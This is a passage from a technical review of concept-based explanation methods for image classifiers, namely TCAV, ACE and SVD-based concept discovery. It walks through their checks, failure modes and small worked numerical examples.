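The concept can also appear in the same place in all the example images. If all the striped objects are on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". This can happen if the analyst keeps every grid value instead of averaging each grid.

To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV's components back into the grid and compute the length of the part at each location, which they call the *spatial norm*. A location with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score. In Elements, CAVs trained on stripes at the left had their largest norms there. They also had high scores for the class "striped triangles on the left", while CAVs for stripes on the right often had no significant effect. Such vectors can therefore show whether a network treats a concept differently in different places.

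In the melanoma network, the norms for the medical concepts were highest in the centre, where the lesions are. In the earlier layers, the norms for dark corners were highest in the corners, but the norms for dark borders were high only at the top. The researchers suspected that the example images were lopsided, so they retrained the CAVs for the confounders on randomly flipped copies. The norms hardly changed, but accuracy improved and the scores became significant in more layers. The results now gave weak evidence that the network is sensitive to dark corners.

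### Layers that disagree

Rulers are a plausible shortcut for a melanoma classifier. Rane and colleagues report that they are more common in the melanoma images of ISIC 2019, with a correlation of 0.18. Nicolson and colleagues reached no conclusion about this shortcut because two layers gave conflicting results. In one layer, the score for "ruler" was higher than that of random CAVs, which suggests that a ruler makes a melanoma prediction more likely. In a later layer, the score was lower than that of random CAVs, which suggests that a ruler makes the prediction less likely. The accuracies of the CAVs in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so there was little reason to trust one layer's result over the other's.

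Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two CAVs from different layers can almost never have exactly the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers. A vector v₁ in the earlier layer and a vector v₂ in the later one are consistent if, for every activation a,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If v₁ adds 1 to a neuron's value, the ReLU's output rises from 2 to 3 when the value was 2, but stays at 0 when the value was −3, so no single v₂ matches both changes. More generally, the researchers prove that consistency requires f to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly every time the activation moves by v₁. In a ResNet50, even a v₂ optimised to match v₁ left an error.

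They also measured how often the scores disagree in practice. Their *layer consistency score* is

|2(p − 0.5)|,

where p is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. It is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. On average, then, about 92 and 93% of the layers were on the majority side. The averages conceal some serious disagreements, since 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. With the eight layers tested for ImageNet, 0.5 means that two layers contradict the other six.

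Accurate CAVs still gave contradictory results in different layers. The CAVs for shape concepts in Elements had accuracies above 93% in every layer tested, but for "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the next. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that each layer represents a different version of a concept. Images generated to match the CAVs for "car" showed boxy shapes in earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars in later ones.

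*GCAV* (2025) proposes a single global vector for each concept, which a trained decoder translates into a vector for every layer. This may make the scores easier to compare, but it could hide a real difference if the layers represent different things. Changes between layers can be informative. With their variance-based method, Rane and colleagues found the synthetic lens in the early layers of both a network that relied on it and one trained without it. It remained important up to the output only in the network that relied on it.

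### What more random images can fix

Each new random negative set gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this variation in theory and in experiments on images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. They found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For a CAV computed by subtracting means, the total variance is exactly

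tr(Σ)/N,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples' activations and tr adds up the variances of the individual neurons. Doubling N halves it.

In many experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. The score counts only whether each directional derivative is positive, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a derivative close to zero and change the count. Averaging the scores from s independent runs works better, since the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend a large N for a stable vector, and several runs with a moderate N for a stable score.

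Neither remedy corrects a badly chosen contrast. As N grows, the mean of the negative set approaches the mean of its population, so the CAV approaches the difference between the concept's mean and that population mean. In the example with blood vessels, adding vessel-free lesions brings the CAV for "irregular" closer to (2, 1), which still mostly indicates visible vessels. Every repeated run has the same bias, so the significance test can't detect the problem. More random images also don't correct errors in the concept's own examples. Adding examples makes the CAV more stable, but Wenkmann and Garreau note that a larger set can still illustrate the concept poorly.

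### Checks and their limits

In addition to the usual checks for accuracy and significance, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and inspecting the spatial norms.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | A CAV that barely separates its concept | A CAV that separates the images by something else |
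| Repeated runs and a significance test | Results due to chance | A bias that all the runs share |
| CAVs in several layers | A conclusion that depends on the layer | A misleading contrast, which affects every layer |
| Similarities between related concepts | Opposites that point the same way, or unexpected entanglement | Entanglement with a concept that is not on the list |
| Spatial norms | Dependence on a location | The wrong concept in the right place |

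The melanoma study contains examples of the last column. The medical concepts had fairly consistent scores across layers, and their spatial norms were in the expected place. Only the comparison of similarities revealed that opposites were too close. This comparison stops being useful if the analyst forces the CAVs apart. The penalty that Erogullari and colleagues propose pushes all CAVs towards right angles, so it would remove the suspicious similarity between regular and irregular vessels without showing whether either vector now represented its label. The comparison also requires knowing how the concepts should be related. This is known from medicine for regular and irregular streaks, but a ruler has no natural opposite.

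## Clustering image segments: the ACE method on ImageNet

Every check on a CAV starts from a concept that someone had to list. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues published ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), the first widely used method that needs neither a list nor hand-picked examples. ACE cuts photographs of one class into pieces and groups the pieces that the network represents similarly. Each group serves as the example set for a CAV. Researchers have since replaced most of ACE's parts, and they designed many later methods in response to its problems.

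### Three criteria for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues consider a precise definition of "concept" difficult, so they list three properties that a discovered concept should have:

- *Meaningfulness*: an example means something on its own, and means much the same to different people. A patch of fur can pass this test, but a single pixel can't.
- *Coherency*: the examples look alike, and look different from the examples of other concepts.
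- *Importance*: the network needs the concept to predict the class correctly.

The first two properties concern people, and the third concerns the network. ACE ranks concepts by their TCAV scores, which don't quite measure the third property. If a network can recognise a class by either of two cues, both cues can have high scores even though the network could still recognise the class if one were missing.

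### From photographs to a ranked list

The experiments used Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and 100 of its 1,000 classes, with 50 training photographs per class. ACE first divides every photograph into segments with the SLIC algorithm, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as k-means applied to pixels. Each pixel is a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position, so a segment is a compact region of similar colour. ACE does this at three resolutions, because a large segment may contain a whole object and a small one only a part or a texture.

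Because the network accepts images of only one size, ACE surrounds each segment with grey and enlarges it to that size without preserving its proportions. It then computes the segments' activations, clusters them with k-means, discards the outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster. Each step uses a setting in place of a decision that a person would otherwise make.

| Step | What a person would decide | What decides it in ACE |
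|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Which parts of a photograph mean something | SLIC with 15, 50 and 80 segments |
| Comparison | Which parts look alike | Distances between activations in the layer mixed_8 |
| Clustering | How many concepts to look for | k = 25 |
| Removing segments | Which examples don't fit | Only the 40 segments nearest each centre stay |
| Removing clusters | Which concepts are too rare to matter | Thresholds for the number of photographs and segments |
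| Ranking | Which concepts to test | TCAV scores for all remaining clusters |

The three resolutions produce about 7,250 segments per class, of which at most 1,000 remain. Ghorbani and colleagues chose layer mixed_8 as a compromise, since earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures and later ones for comparing objects. They also tried other clustering algorithms, one of which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the three resolutions but defaults to a different layer and 10 clusters. Users can change these settings, so two analysts can get different concepts from the same network. A person must still name the clusters, as *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) notes.

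### Whether people recognise the concepts

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an *intruder test*, in which participants picked the one image out of six that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for discovered concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset, with 15 questions of each kind. Both results are close to the maximum, so the test can't show which set is more coherent. ACE had also already removed the segments that fitted each cluster worst.

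In a second experiment, 30 participants saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions were one of the two most common words.

The researchers conclude that the concepts have consistent meanings for different people, but this overstates the agreement on some of them. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These descriptions suggest different behaviour, because a network that responds to faces may not respond to a person seen from behind. The participants' responses don't show which description fits the network.

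### Removing concepts and stitching them together

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures of importance from research on pixels. The *smallest sufficient concepts* are the smallest set from which the network can still predict the class. The *smallest destroying concepts* are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. They added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores instead of searching through all possible sets.

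They did this with 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes, assigning each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. With only the top five concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right.

This is good evidence that the top concepts include much of what the network uses, but removal is a crude test. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, note that ACE deletes a concept by painting its pixels grey. Grey may not erase the concept completely, and it may affect other concepts. Photographs with grey holes are also unlike the training data, so the network may respond to them unpredictably. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their ranking with a random order, which partly controls for this but doesn't rule out that the top concepts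 cover more of the image.

In another test, the researchers made 100 images per class by placing examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of the images correctly. For over half of the classes, it was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The network can often recognise a class from a few pieces without their normal arrangement. In the remaining classes, the arrangement or some missing concept may matter more.

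### Basketball jerseys

Many of the results matched human intuition. For example, the lettering on a police van was important and the asphalt beneath it was not. For basketball, however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs of this class and found a jersey in 48.

An analyst choosing concepts for "basketball" would probably begin with the ball, the hoop and the court, because these define the game. The scores for those three would not show that clothing mattered. ACE found jerseys without anyone having to think of them in advance, because they were in nearly every photograph and formed segments that the network represented similarly.

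Correlation with another concept could also produce a high TCAV score, but the stitched images are more direct evidence that the network uses jerseys, because pieces of jerseys on a blank background seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball". An analyst can also take this as a new hypothesis and test it, for instance with photographs of a ball and no players.

### Grey padding and changes of scale

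The segments ACE feeds to a network look very different from the network's training images. This caused problems when *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to microscope images of skin tissue. The networks treated the outline of the segments against the grey background as a sign of cancer. As a result, the extracted concepts seemed random or meaningless, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class.

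The problem disappeared when the researchers covered random areas of the training images with grey, so that the networks learned to ignore the grey. This remedy requires retraining the network, so it doesn't help explain an existing one. The researchers also kept the segments at their original scale because cell size is medically important.

Size matters in factories too, where a large hole may be a defect even if a small one is normal. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues tested ACE on a network that detects cracks in concrete with 99.9% accuracy. The photographs contain no other notable feature, so the network almost certainly relies on the cracks. Yet only 20% of ACE's concepts contained cracks, and most of those had TCAV scores near zero. The highest score for any concept was 0.61.

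A score of zero means that the CAV lowers the class score for every image. The choice of contrast images could explain how this happens to a concept made of cracks. ACE compares enlarged, padded segments with complete random photographs. Suppose the segments' mean activation is c + g, where c comes from their content and g from the padding and enlargement, and the random photographs have a mean of m. Subtracting the means gives a CAV of

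(c + g) − m = (c − m) + g.

If moving along c − m raises the crack score by 1 but moving along g lowers it by 2, moving along the CAV lowers the score overall, so the concept appears to count against the class. If the analyst prepares the random images the same way as the segments, g occurs in both means and cancels out, assuming its effect is additive.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues make this change in their method, SPACE. They also cut the photographs into squares, keep those that a saliency map marks as important, and fill an image with copies of each square instead of enlarging the square. In two example runs, SPACE found a single concept, cracks, with a score of 1.0. Because SPACE differs from ACE in several ways, these runs don't show which change helped most.

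In their wider comparison, the researchers counted how many concepts matched the intended meaning of each class. This measure is reasonable for concrete, but a method scores higher on it by finding what people expect, so the jerseys would have counted against ACE.

### Rare concepts and concepts without an outline

Jerseys were an easy case because they were so common. ACE keeps a cluster only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

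- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more segments than photographs.
- There are more than twice as many segments as photographs.

Suppose a watermark appears in five of the 50 photographs and forms one segment at each resolution, for a total of 15 segments. Even if k-means puts them in a cluster of their own, the cluster fails all three conditions, and ACE discards it before anyone sees it. The rule is meant to remove segments like a patch of grass in a single photograph, from which we learn little about police vans. But it can also remove a shortcut that affects one photograph in ten, which an auditor may need to find.

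Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is limited to concepts made up of groups of pixels. A segment can't show how many objects there are or how they are arranged. Because a segment also doesn't show where in the image it came from, Sauter and colleagues left out an experiment in which the correct label depended on the tissue at the centre of the image.

They did test several other faults that they had planted. When every cancer image had a red square in one corner, ACE returned a cluster in which all the segments showed the square. A second network could tell melanoma from other tissue by the look of the slides, because the two kinds of image came from different datasets. Colour and brightness are visible in every segment even though they have no outline, and ACE returned one significant concept. Its meaning was hard to recognise by eye, as the researchers concede, so someone who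 didn't already suspect the slides might have missed it. The researchers confirmed it by listing where the segments came from, and all were from the same dataset.

### The number of clusters

ACE can also return the same concept more than once. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently or whether they should be merged. Sauter and colleagues chose the number of clusters by trial and error, reducing it when they noticed duplicates and increasing it when a cluster mixed different things. The method then depends again on the analyst's idea of a proper concept.

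A formula can make this choice instead. *CENDRe* (2026), which extracts concepts from networks that process time series, uses *silhouette analysis*. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its cluster and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 if the point fits its own cluster much better than any other. A point alone in its cluster counts as 0. For the points 1, 2, 6 and 7, the average is about 0.80 with the two natural pairs and 0.39 if one pair is split. The formula favours well-separated clusters, but these need not be the distinctions that a person would draw. The three ocean surfaces might be well separated in the network's latent space.

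### Better segments

SLIC groups pixels only by colour and position. According to *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025), it often merges an object with its background or splits a large object into pieces. Newer methods use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects in all kinds of images. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM to concept-based explanation, and *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) used it to address the weaknesses of ACE.

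Their method, HU-MCD, sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments that SAM finds per image. For ten ImageNet classes, this average ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans. HU-MCD also avoids grey padding and resizing. It passes a mask through the network with the image and, after the first layer, discards values that depend only on the hidden area. Participants in a study understood the resulting concepts better than those from ACE.

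The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* compares this masking with two methods that surround each segment with grey. One keeps the segment at its original size, which leaves a lot of grey around small segments. The other crops and enlarges the segment as ACE does, which reduces the grey but distorts the scale. The two methods gave similar results when the researchers removed and added concepts, and both did worse than masking. The researchers infer that distorting the scale is also harmful, since it cancelled out the advantage of having less grey.

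SAM's better outlines also bias the method towards things that have outlines. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that HU-MCD finds objects and large parts, such as "airplane tail" and "sky", but struggles with colours, textures and subtypes of objects. ACE's smaller segments did capture textures such as asphalt.

Clearer concepts may also not fully explain the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja used a weighted sum of five HU-MCD concepts per class to reproduce the output of an object classifier. The sum gave the same top answer as the network for 99.7% of images. But matching the network's probabilities for all classes would have required moving an average of 38% of the probability between classes.

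In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) reran ACE on 10,000 ImageNet images and compared it with three newer methods that factorise the activations. ACE did worse than all three at restoring accuracy, which rose more slowly as its top concepts were added, but removing those concepts lowered accuracy slightly more than with one of the three.

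## Singular vectors refined by clustering: the method step by step

ACE can find only concepts that are visible in a piece of a photograph. Graziani and colleagues leave the photographs whole and use SVD to find directions in the activations. They rank these directions for each class with a gradient-based score, and use clustering to split any direction that responds to several unrelated things.

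A small example illustrates every step. Suppose a layer has two channels and the probe dataset has four images. Two images show concept A and have the activation a = (1, 0). The other two show concept B and have the activation b = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, an angle of about 53°. The method succeeds if it returns a and b.

### From feature maps to singular vectors

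The analyst runs the images through the feature extractor, averages each channel's grid to a single number (*global average pooling*), and stores each image's averages as a column of the activation matrix Φ. Graziani and colleagues mainly use Mixed_7b, a layer near the end of Inception-V3 with 2,048 channels. To save memory, they keep one in ten of ImageNet's training images, so Φ has 2,048 rows and roughly 128,000 columns.

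In the example, the rows of Φ are (1, 1, 0.6, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8). The left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of ΦΦᵀ, meaning the directions that this matrix only stretches. Its rows are (2.72, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.28), and its eigenvalues are 3.2 and 0.8. Their square roots are the singular values, 1.79 and 0.89. The singular vectors are

u₁ = (0.894, 0.447) and u₂ = (0.447, −0.894).

Working from ΦΦᵀ also helps with real data, because the method never uses the matrix V. For 128,000 images, V would have about 16 billion entries.

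| Images | Activation | Coefficient along u₁ | Coefficient along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (two images) | (1, 0) | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| B (two images) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.894 | −0.447 |

Since all the vectors have length one, these coefficients are also cosine similarities. The direction u₁ is equally similar to both concepts, so it is polysemantic. The direction u₂ distinguishes them, but only as opposite ends of one axis, and neither direction equals a or b.

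The averaging has already discarded some information by this point. Suppose each channel's grid is a row of five cells, and compare two images of concept B:

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B₂ | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |

In B₁ both channels respond in the same place, perhaps to one object with two properties, while in B₂ they respond in different places, perhaps to two objects. The SVD and the clustering use identical numbers for both images, so they can't distinguish them. They also can't distinguish a small, strong response from a weak one spread over the whole image.

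### What the first vector represents

The mean activation in the example is (0.8, 0.4), which is parallel to u₁. The largest singular value therefore corresponds to what the four images have in common. If the analyst subtracts the mean first, the activations become (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4). All the variation then lies along u₂, and u₁ disappears from the result.

In a layer without negative activations, such as Mixed_7b, a best u₁ can always be chosen without negative entries, because making a candidate's negative entries positive never reduces the sum of squared projections onto it. The less the images' activations vary around their mean, the closer u₁ is to the direction of that mean. If every entry of u₁ is positive, all later vectors must mix positive and negative entries to be perpendicular to it, so each contrasts some channels with others, as u₂ does.

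In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) warn that concept vectors in general can have the same problem. If all the activations lie far from the origin, the vectors for different concepts all point to the same part of the latent space.

Graziani and colleagues' formulas don't subtract the mean. The documentation for CDISCO, their published toolkit, describes a function that takes feature maps, gradients, predictions and classes, and returns candidate concepts and "eigenvectors", but it doesn't mention centring either. Users can test whether the code centres the activations by adding the same vector to every activation passed to the decomposition. If the code centres them, the directions won't change, but otherwise they generally will.

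### Ranking the directions

The SVD uses only the feature extractor, so a direction with a large singular value may have no effect on the prediction. Graziani and colleagues therefore replace the order of the singular values with a ranking that also uses the downstream predictor.

As in TCAV, they start from the directional derivative. They then multiply it by the activation's coefficient along the same direction. This avoids giving a high rank to a direction that would matter if it were present but hardly occurs, or to one that is strongly present but has no effect. For an input x, the score of direction uⱼ is

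sⱼ(x) = (uⱼ · ∇ψ) × (uⱼ · φ(x)),

where ∇ψ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The ranking uses the mean of sⱼ(x) over all the inputs. Because the singular vectors form a complete set of perpendicular axes, an input's scores add up to ∇ψ · φ(x). If the output is a weighted sum of the activation's components, that total is the output itself.

Suppose the output in the example is w · φ(x) with w = (0, 1), so it equals the second channel. The gradient is w for every image, and its components along u₁ and u₂ are 0.447 and −0.894.

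| Images | Output | Score of u₁ | Score of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean of all images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

u₁ ranks first by mean score and u₂ seems irrelevant, even though the output is twice as sensitive to movement along u₂. The contributions of u₂ cancel in the mean because they lower the output for A and raise it for B. But only u₂ explains why the output is higher for B, since u₁ contributes 0.4 to the output for every image.

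Graziani and colleagues solve this by comparing classes. For class k, let g be a direction's mean score over the images of that class, and let g⁻ and σ⁻ be the mean and standard deviation of its scores over all the other images. The direction's importance for the class is

z = (g − g⁻) / σ⁻.

The method keeps the M directions with the highest z, and M is often set to 1. If the output in the example is the score for class B, the difference g − g⁻ is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for u₁ and 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 for u₂. The two A images are identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Real images vary, and with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both directions, z would be 0 for u₁ and 4 for u₂.

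The comparison also removes much of the distortion from uncentred activations, because a contribution that is the same for every image cancels. But it ranks what sets a class apart, which may differ from what the network uses to recognise it. In the example, u₁ has an importance of zero even though it supplies half of the output for B. Similarly, if a network uses fur to recognise every breed of dog, fur may rank low for each of them. Dividing by the standard deviation can also give trivial directions a high rank. A difference of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a z of 10, which is higher than the 4 for u₂.

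### Details that change the ranking

The general formula projects the gradient and the activation onto the singular vectors and then multiplies the two projections. The version for image classes first multiplies the gradient and the activation channel by channel, then averages over the grid and projects the result onto the singular vectors.

The two orders give different rankings. For the B images, the channel-by-channel products are (0 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (0, 0.8), and projecting them gives 0.36 for u₁ and −0.72 for u₂. For the A images, both products are zero. With equal standard deviations, u₁ now ranks first for class B and u₂ last. The SVD could equally well have returned −u₂, which would score 0.72 and rank first, so the ranking from this formula depends on the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors.

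The general formula doesn't have this problem, because uⱼ appears in both factors and a change of sign cancels. To use it with grids, an implementer can project the gradient and the activation onto uⱼ at each location, multiply the two projections, and average the products. Averaging each grid before multiplying would give a different result. If the activations are 2 and 0 at two locations and the gradients are 0 and 2, the average product is 0, but the product of the averages is 1.

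The formulas for g⁻ and σ⁻, which cover the images of other classes, are also ambiguous because they use the gradient for a class k′ that Graziani and colleagues don't define. It is probably the class of each image, in which case the method compares a direction's support for class B in B images with its support for class A in A images. The calculation above used the score for B throughout. If we use the score for A on the A images instead, and that score is the first channel, the A images give 0.8 for u₁ and 0.2 for u₂, and the differences become −0.4 and 0.2. The direction u₂ still ranks first, but in other cases the two readings could rank the directions differently.

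The choice of output also affects how much each image counts. Graziani and colleagues use the predicted probability of the class, which hardly changes once the network is confident. In a network with two classes, the probability p has derivative p(1 − p) with respect to the score it is computed from. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an image that leaves the network undecided can count about 25 times as much as one it recognises with confidence. Using the score instead of the probability avoids this.

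### Splitting a direction into clusters

An earlier version of the method, described in the workshop paper *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), ended with the ranking. It used the top singular vectors themselves as the concepts, and a person inspected the images with the largest coefficients along them. In the example, that person would get u₁ or u₂, but neither a nor b.

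The later version adds a clustering step that O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, had developed for single neurons. Applied to a singular vector, it works as follows:

1. Take the images with the highest coefficients along the direction. O'Mahony and colleagues use the top 100.
2. Group their activations by hierarchical clustering, and count the groups that remain at a chosen distance threshold.
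3. Run k-means with that number of groups.
4. Remove outliers, then remove any group with fewer than five images.
5. Average the activations in each remaining group and divide by the length of the result. These vectors are the concept vectors.

The method uses the direction to select images but clusters them by their activations in all channels, so two images with equal coefficients along a direction can end up in different groups. In the example, all four images have a coefficient of 0.894 along u₁, but their activations form two groups whose means are exactly a and b. The method therefore recovers both concepts, provided the minimum group size allows groups of two.

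O'Mahony and colleagues measure the distance between groups with *Ward linkage*, which always makes the merger that increases the variance within groups least. As common software libraries compute it, the distance between groups of n₁ and n₂ points is

√(2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × ‖c₁ − c₂‖,

where c₁ and c₂ are the groups' means. The distance between a and b is 0.894, so the two pairs merge at a distance of 1.26. With 50 images of each concept, they would merge only at 6.3. A threshold of 3 would thus find one concept in the first case and two in the second, although the activations are the same. Anyone who changes the number of top images has to adjust the threshold as well.

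O'Mahony and colleagues set the threshold to 15 for Mixed_7b. Neuron 35, for example, responds to apples, to sports scenes and to a few net-like patterns. At a threshold of 15, its top 100 images form three groups. The net-like group has only three images, so it falls below the minimum size and is dropped, and 52 images are left after outliers are removed. Thresholds from about 16 to 28 give two groups straight away. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, some of them with scuba divers. At thresholds between about 14 and 17, the divers form a group of their own, and above 17 they join the rest. O'Mahony and colleagues present this dependence on the threshold as an advantage, because users can choose how fine the concepts should be. It also means the method doesn't determine how many concepts a direction contains.

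Eight people, three of them experts in the field, evaluated the resulting concepts. In four intruder questions, they always found the image that came from another concept. They also agreed with the given labels 97% of the time. This supports the groupings, but telling apples from football pitches is easy, and the sample is very small.

It also helps to know whether the groups are real. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes an index for single neurons that multiplies three quantities: how well separated the groups are, how well they match labelled categories, and how different they are in meaning according to CLIP. Each quantity is calibrated against a null baseline, which represents chance. The index could replace some of the judgement about the threshold, but it would again depend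 on categories that people listed in advance.

*DUNE* (2026) changes what the algorithm clusters. It groups a neuron's strong responses by how much each unit of the previous layer contributed to them. If a neuron responds to dogs, violins and oceans, different earlier units should be responsible in each case. This could separate concepts that have similar activations in the layer itself but depend on different units in the previous layer.

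### Concept maps

To help people interpret a concept vector, Graziani and colleagues make a *concept map*, which shows where in an image the vector responds. At each location p of the grid, the map's value is the dot product of the concept vector v and the activations there:

m(p) = v₁φ₁(p) + v₂φ₂(p) + … + v_dφ_d(p).

The map's average over all locations equals v · φ(x), the image's coefficient along the vector. The map therefore shows how that coefficient is distributed over the image. The mask consists of the pixels where the map is above its 80th percentile.

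For the vector b = (0.6, 0.8), the map of image B₁ is (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and that of B₂ is (1.8, 3.2, 0, 0, 0). Both maps average 1, as they should, but they also show the difference in location that pooling had removed. With five cells, the mask keeps only the highest one, so for B₂ it hides the first cell, which supplies 36% of the response.

If the analyst computes the percentile separately for each map, the mask always shows about a fifth of the image, whether or not the concept is present. For example, suppose an A image has the values (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) in the first channel and only zeros in the second. Its map for b is (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the mask highlights the first cell even though concept B is absent. A single cutoff for all images would let some masks be empty. The full map is also more informative than the mask.

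Networks that take tabular data have no grid to display as a map, so Graziani and colleagues backpropagate gradients to the input and weight the resulting importance values by the elements of the concept vector. The result is a bar chart of input features.

### The wrong end of a singular vector

The clustering recovered a and b from u₁, but the ranking had selected u₂ for class B. If the analyst keeps only u₂ and takes the two images with the highest coefficients, they get the A images (both 0.447), whose mean is a = (1, 0). The method would then explain class B with concept A, even though the class score doesn't respond to A, since w · a = 0.

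u₂ and −u₂ are equally valid singular vectors, but replacing u₂ with −u₂ flips the signs of the coefficients, so the top images are the B images and the method returns b. O'Mahony and colleagues' procedure has this problem when it starts from singular vectors instead of single neurons. A neuron's positive direction is fixed, and after a ReLU its activations are never negative.

An implementer can fix this by choosing the sign separately for each class, so that moving along the direction raises the class score. The gradient of the score for B has a component of −0.894 along u₂, so the implementer should flip u₂ for that class. The implementer can also cluster the images at both ends of every direction. This doubles the number of groups to inspect, but it also finds concepts that count against a class.

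Using a fixed number of top images can also exclude a concept. Suppose 100 images of concept A have a coefficient of 0.90 along a direction, and 100 images of concept B have 0.89. The top 100 then contains no images of B, so the clustering produces only one concept. The method would treat the direction as clean even though it is polysemantic.

### Concepts that occur together

If every image contains both concepts, every activation might be a + b = (1.6, 0.8). The activations then form a single cluster, and its mean, scaled to unit length, is (0.894, 0.447), the same as u₁. These activations contain no information about how to split the sum into a and b, so no threshold would recover the two concepts.

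Concepts that usually, but not always, occur together are also difficult to separate. Suppose some images contain only A, some contain only B, and many contain both. Along u₁, an image with one concept has a coefficient of 0.89, while an image with both has 1.79. If at least 100 images contain both, they fill the top 100, and the clustering leaves out the images with only one concept, which are needed to separate A from B. A longer list of top images would include them, but it would also produce a third cluster for the combination, because clustering puts each image in one group even if the image contains several concepts.

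*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which a ResNet50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The explanation pointed to darkness. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, so the network had learned to associate the two. If a discovery method merges darkness and lanterns into one concept, the explanation can't single out darkness. An analyst with labels has an advantage because the labels can mark the few images in which one concept appears without the other.

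### When the SVD alone can recover the concepts

Leemann and colleagues also prove when PCA is guaranteed to find the true concepts. They assume that a layer has as many concepts as dimensions and that each activation is a sum of concept directions in different amounts. PCA then recovers the directions if three conditions hold:

- The amounts of different concepts are uncorrelated.
- The concept directions are perpendicular.
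- The variances of the amounts are all different, and none is zero.

Even then, the order and the signs of the vectors remain open. The assumption about the number of concepts excludes superposition from the start.

The last condition can fail even in simple cases. Suppose two images have the activation (1, 0) and two have (0, 1). The concepts are perpendicular, but the two singular values are equal, at 1.41. Any pair of perpendicular unit vectors is then a valid set of singular vectors, including (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), which mix the concepts. Adding one image with the weak activation (0.1, 0.1) makes the SVD return this mixed pair, with singular values of 1.42 and 1.41. When two singular values are this close, the directions depend on small details of the probe dataset, such as which tenth of ImageNet the analyst kept.

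When two singular values tie, clustering can separate the concepts that the SVD mixes. Along (0.707, 0.707), all images of both concepts have the same coefficient, but their activations fall into two clear groups. The ranking can still vary because it depends on which of the equivalent directions the SVD returned.

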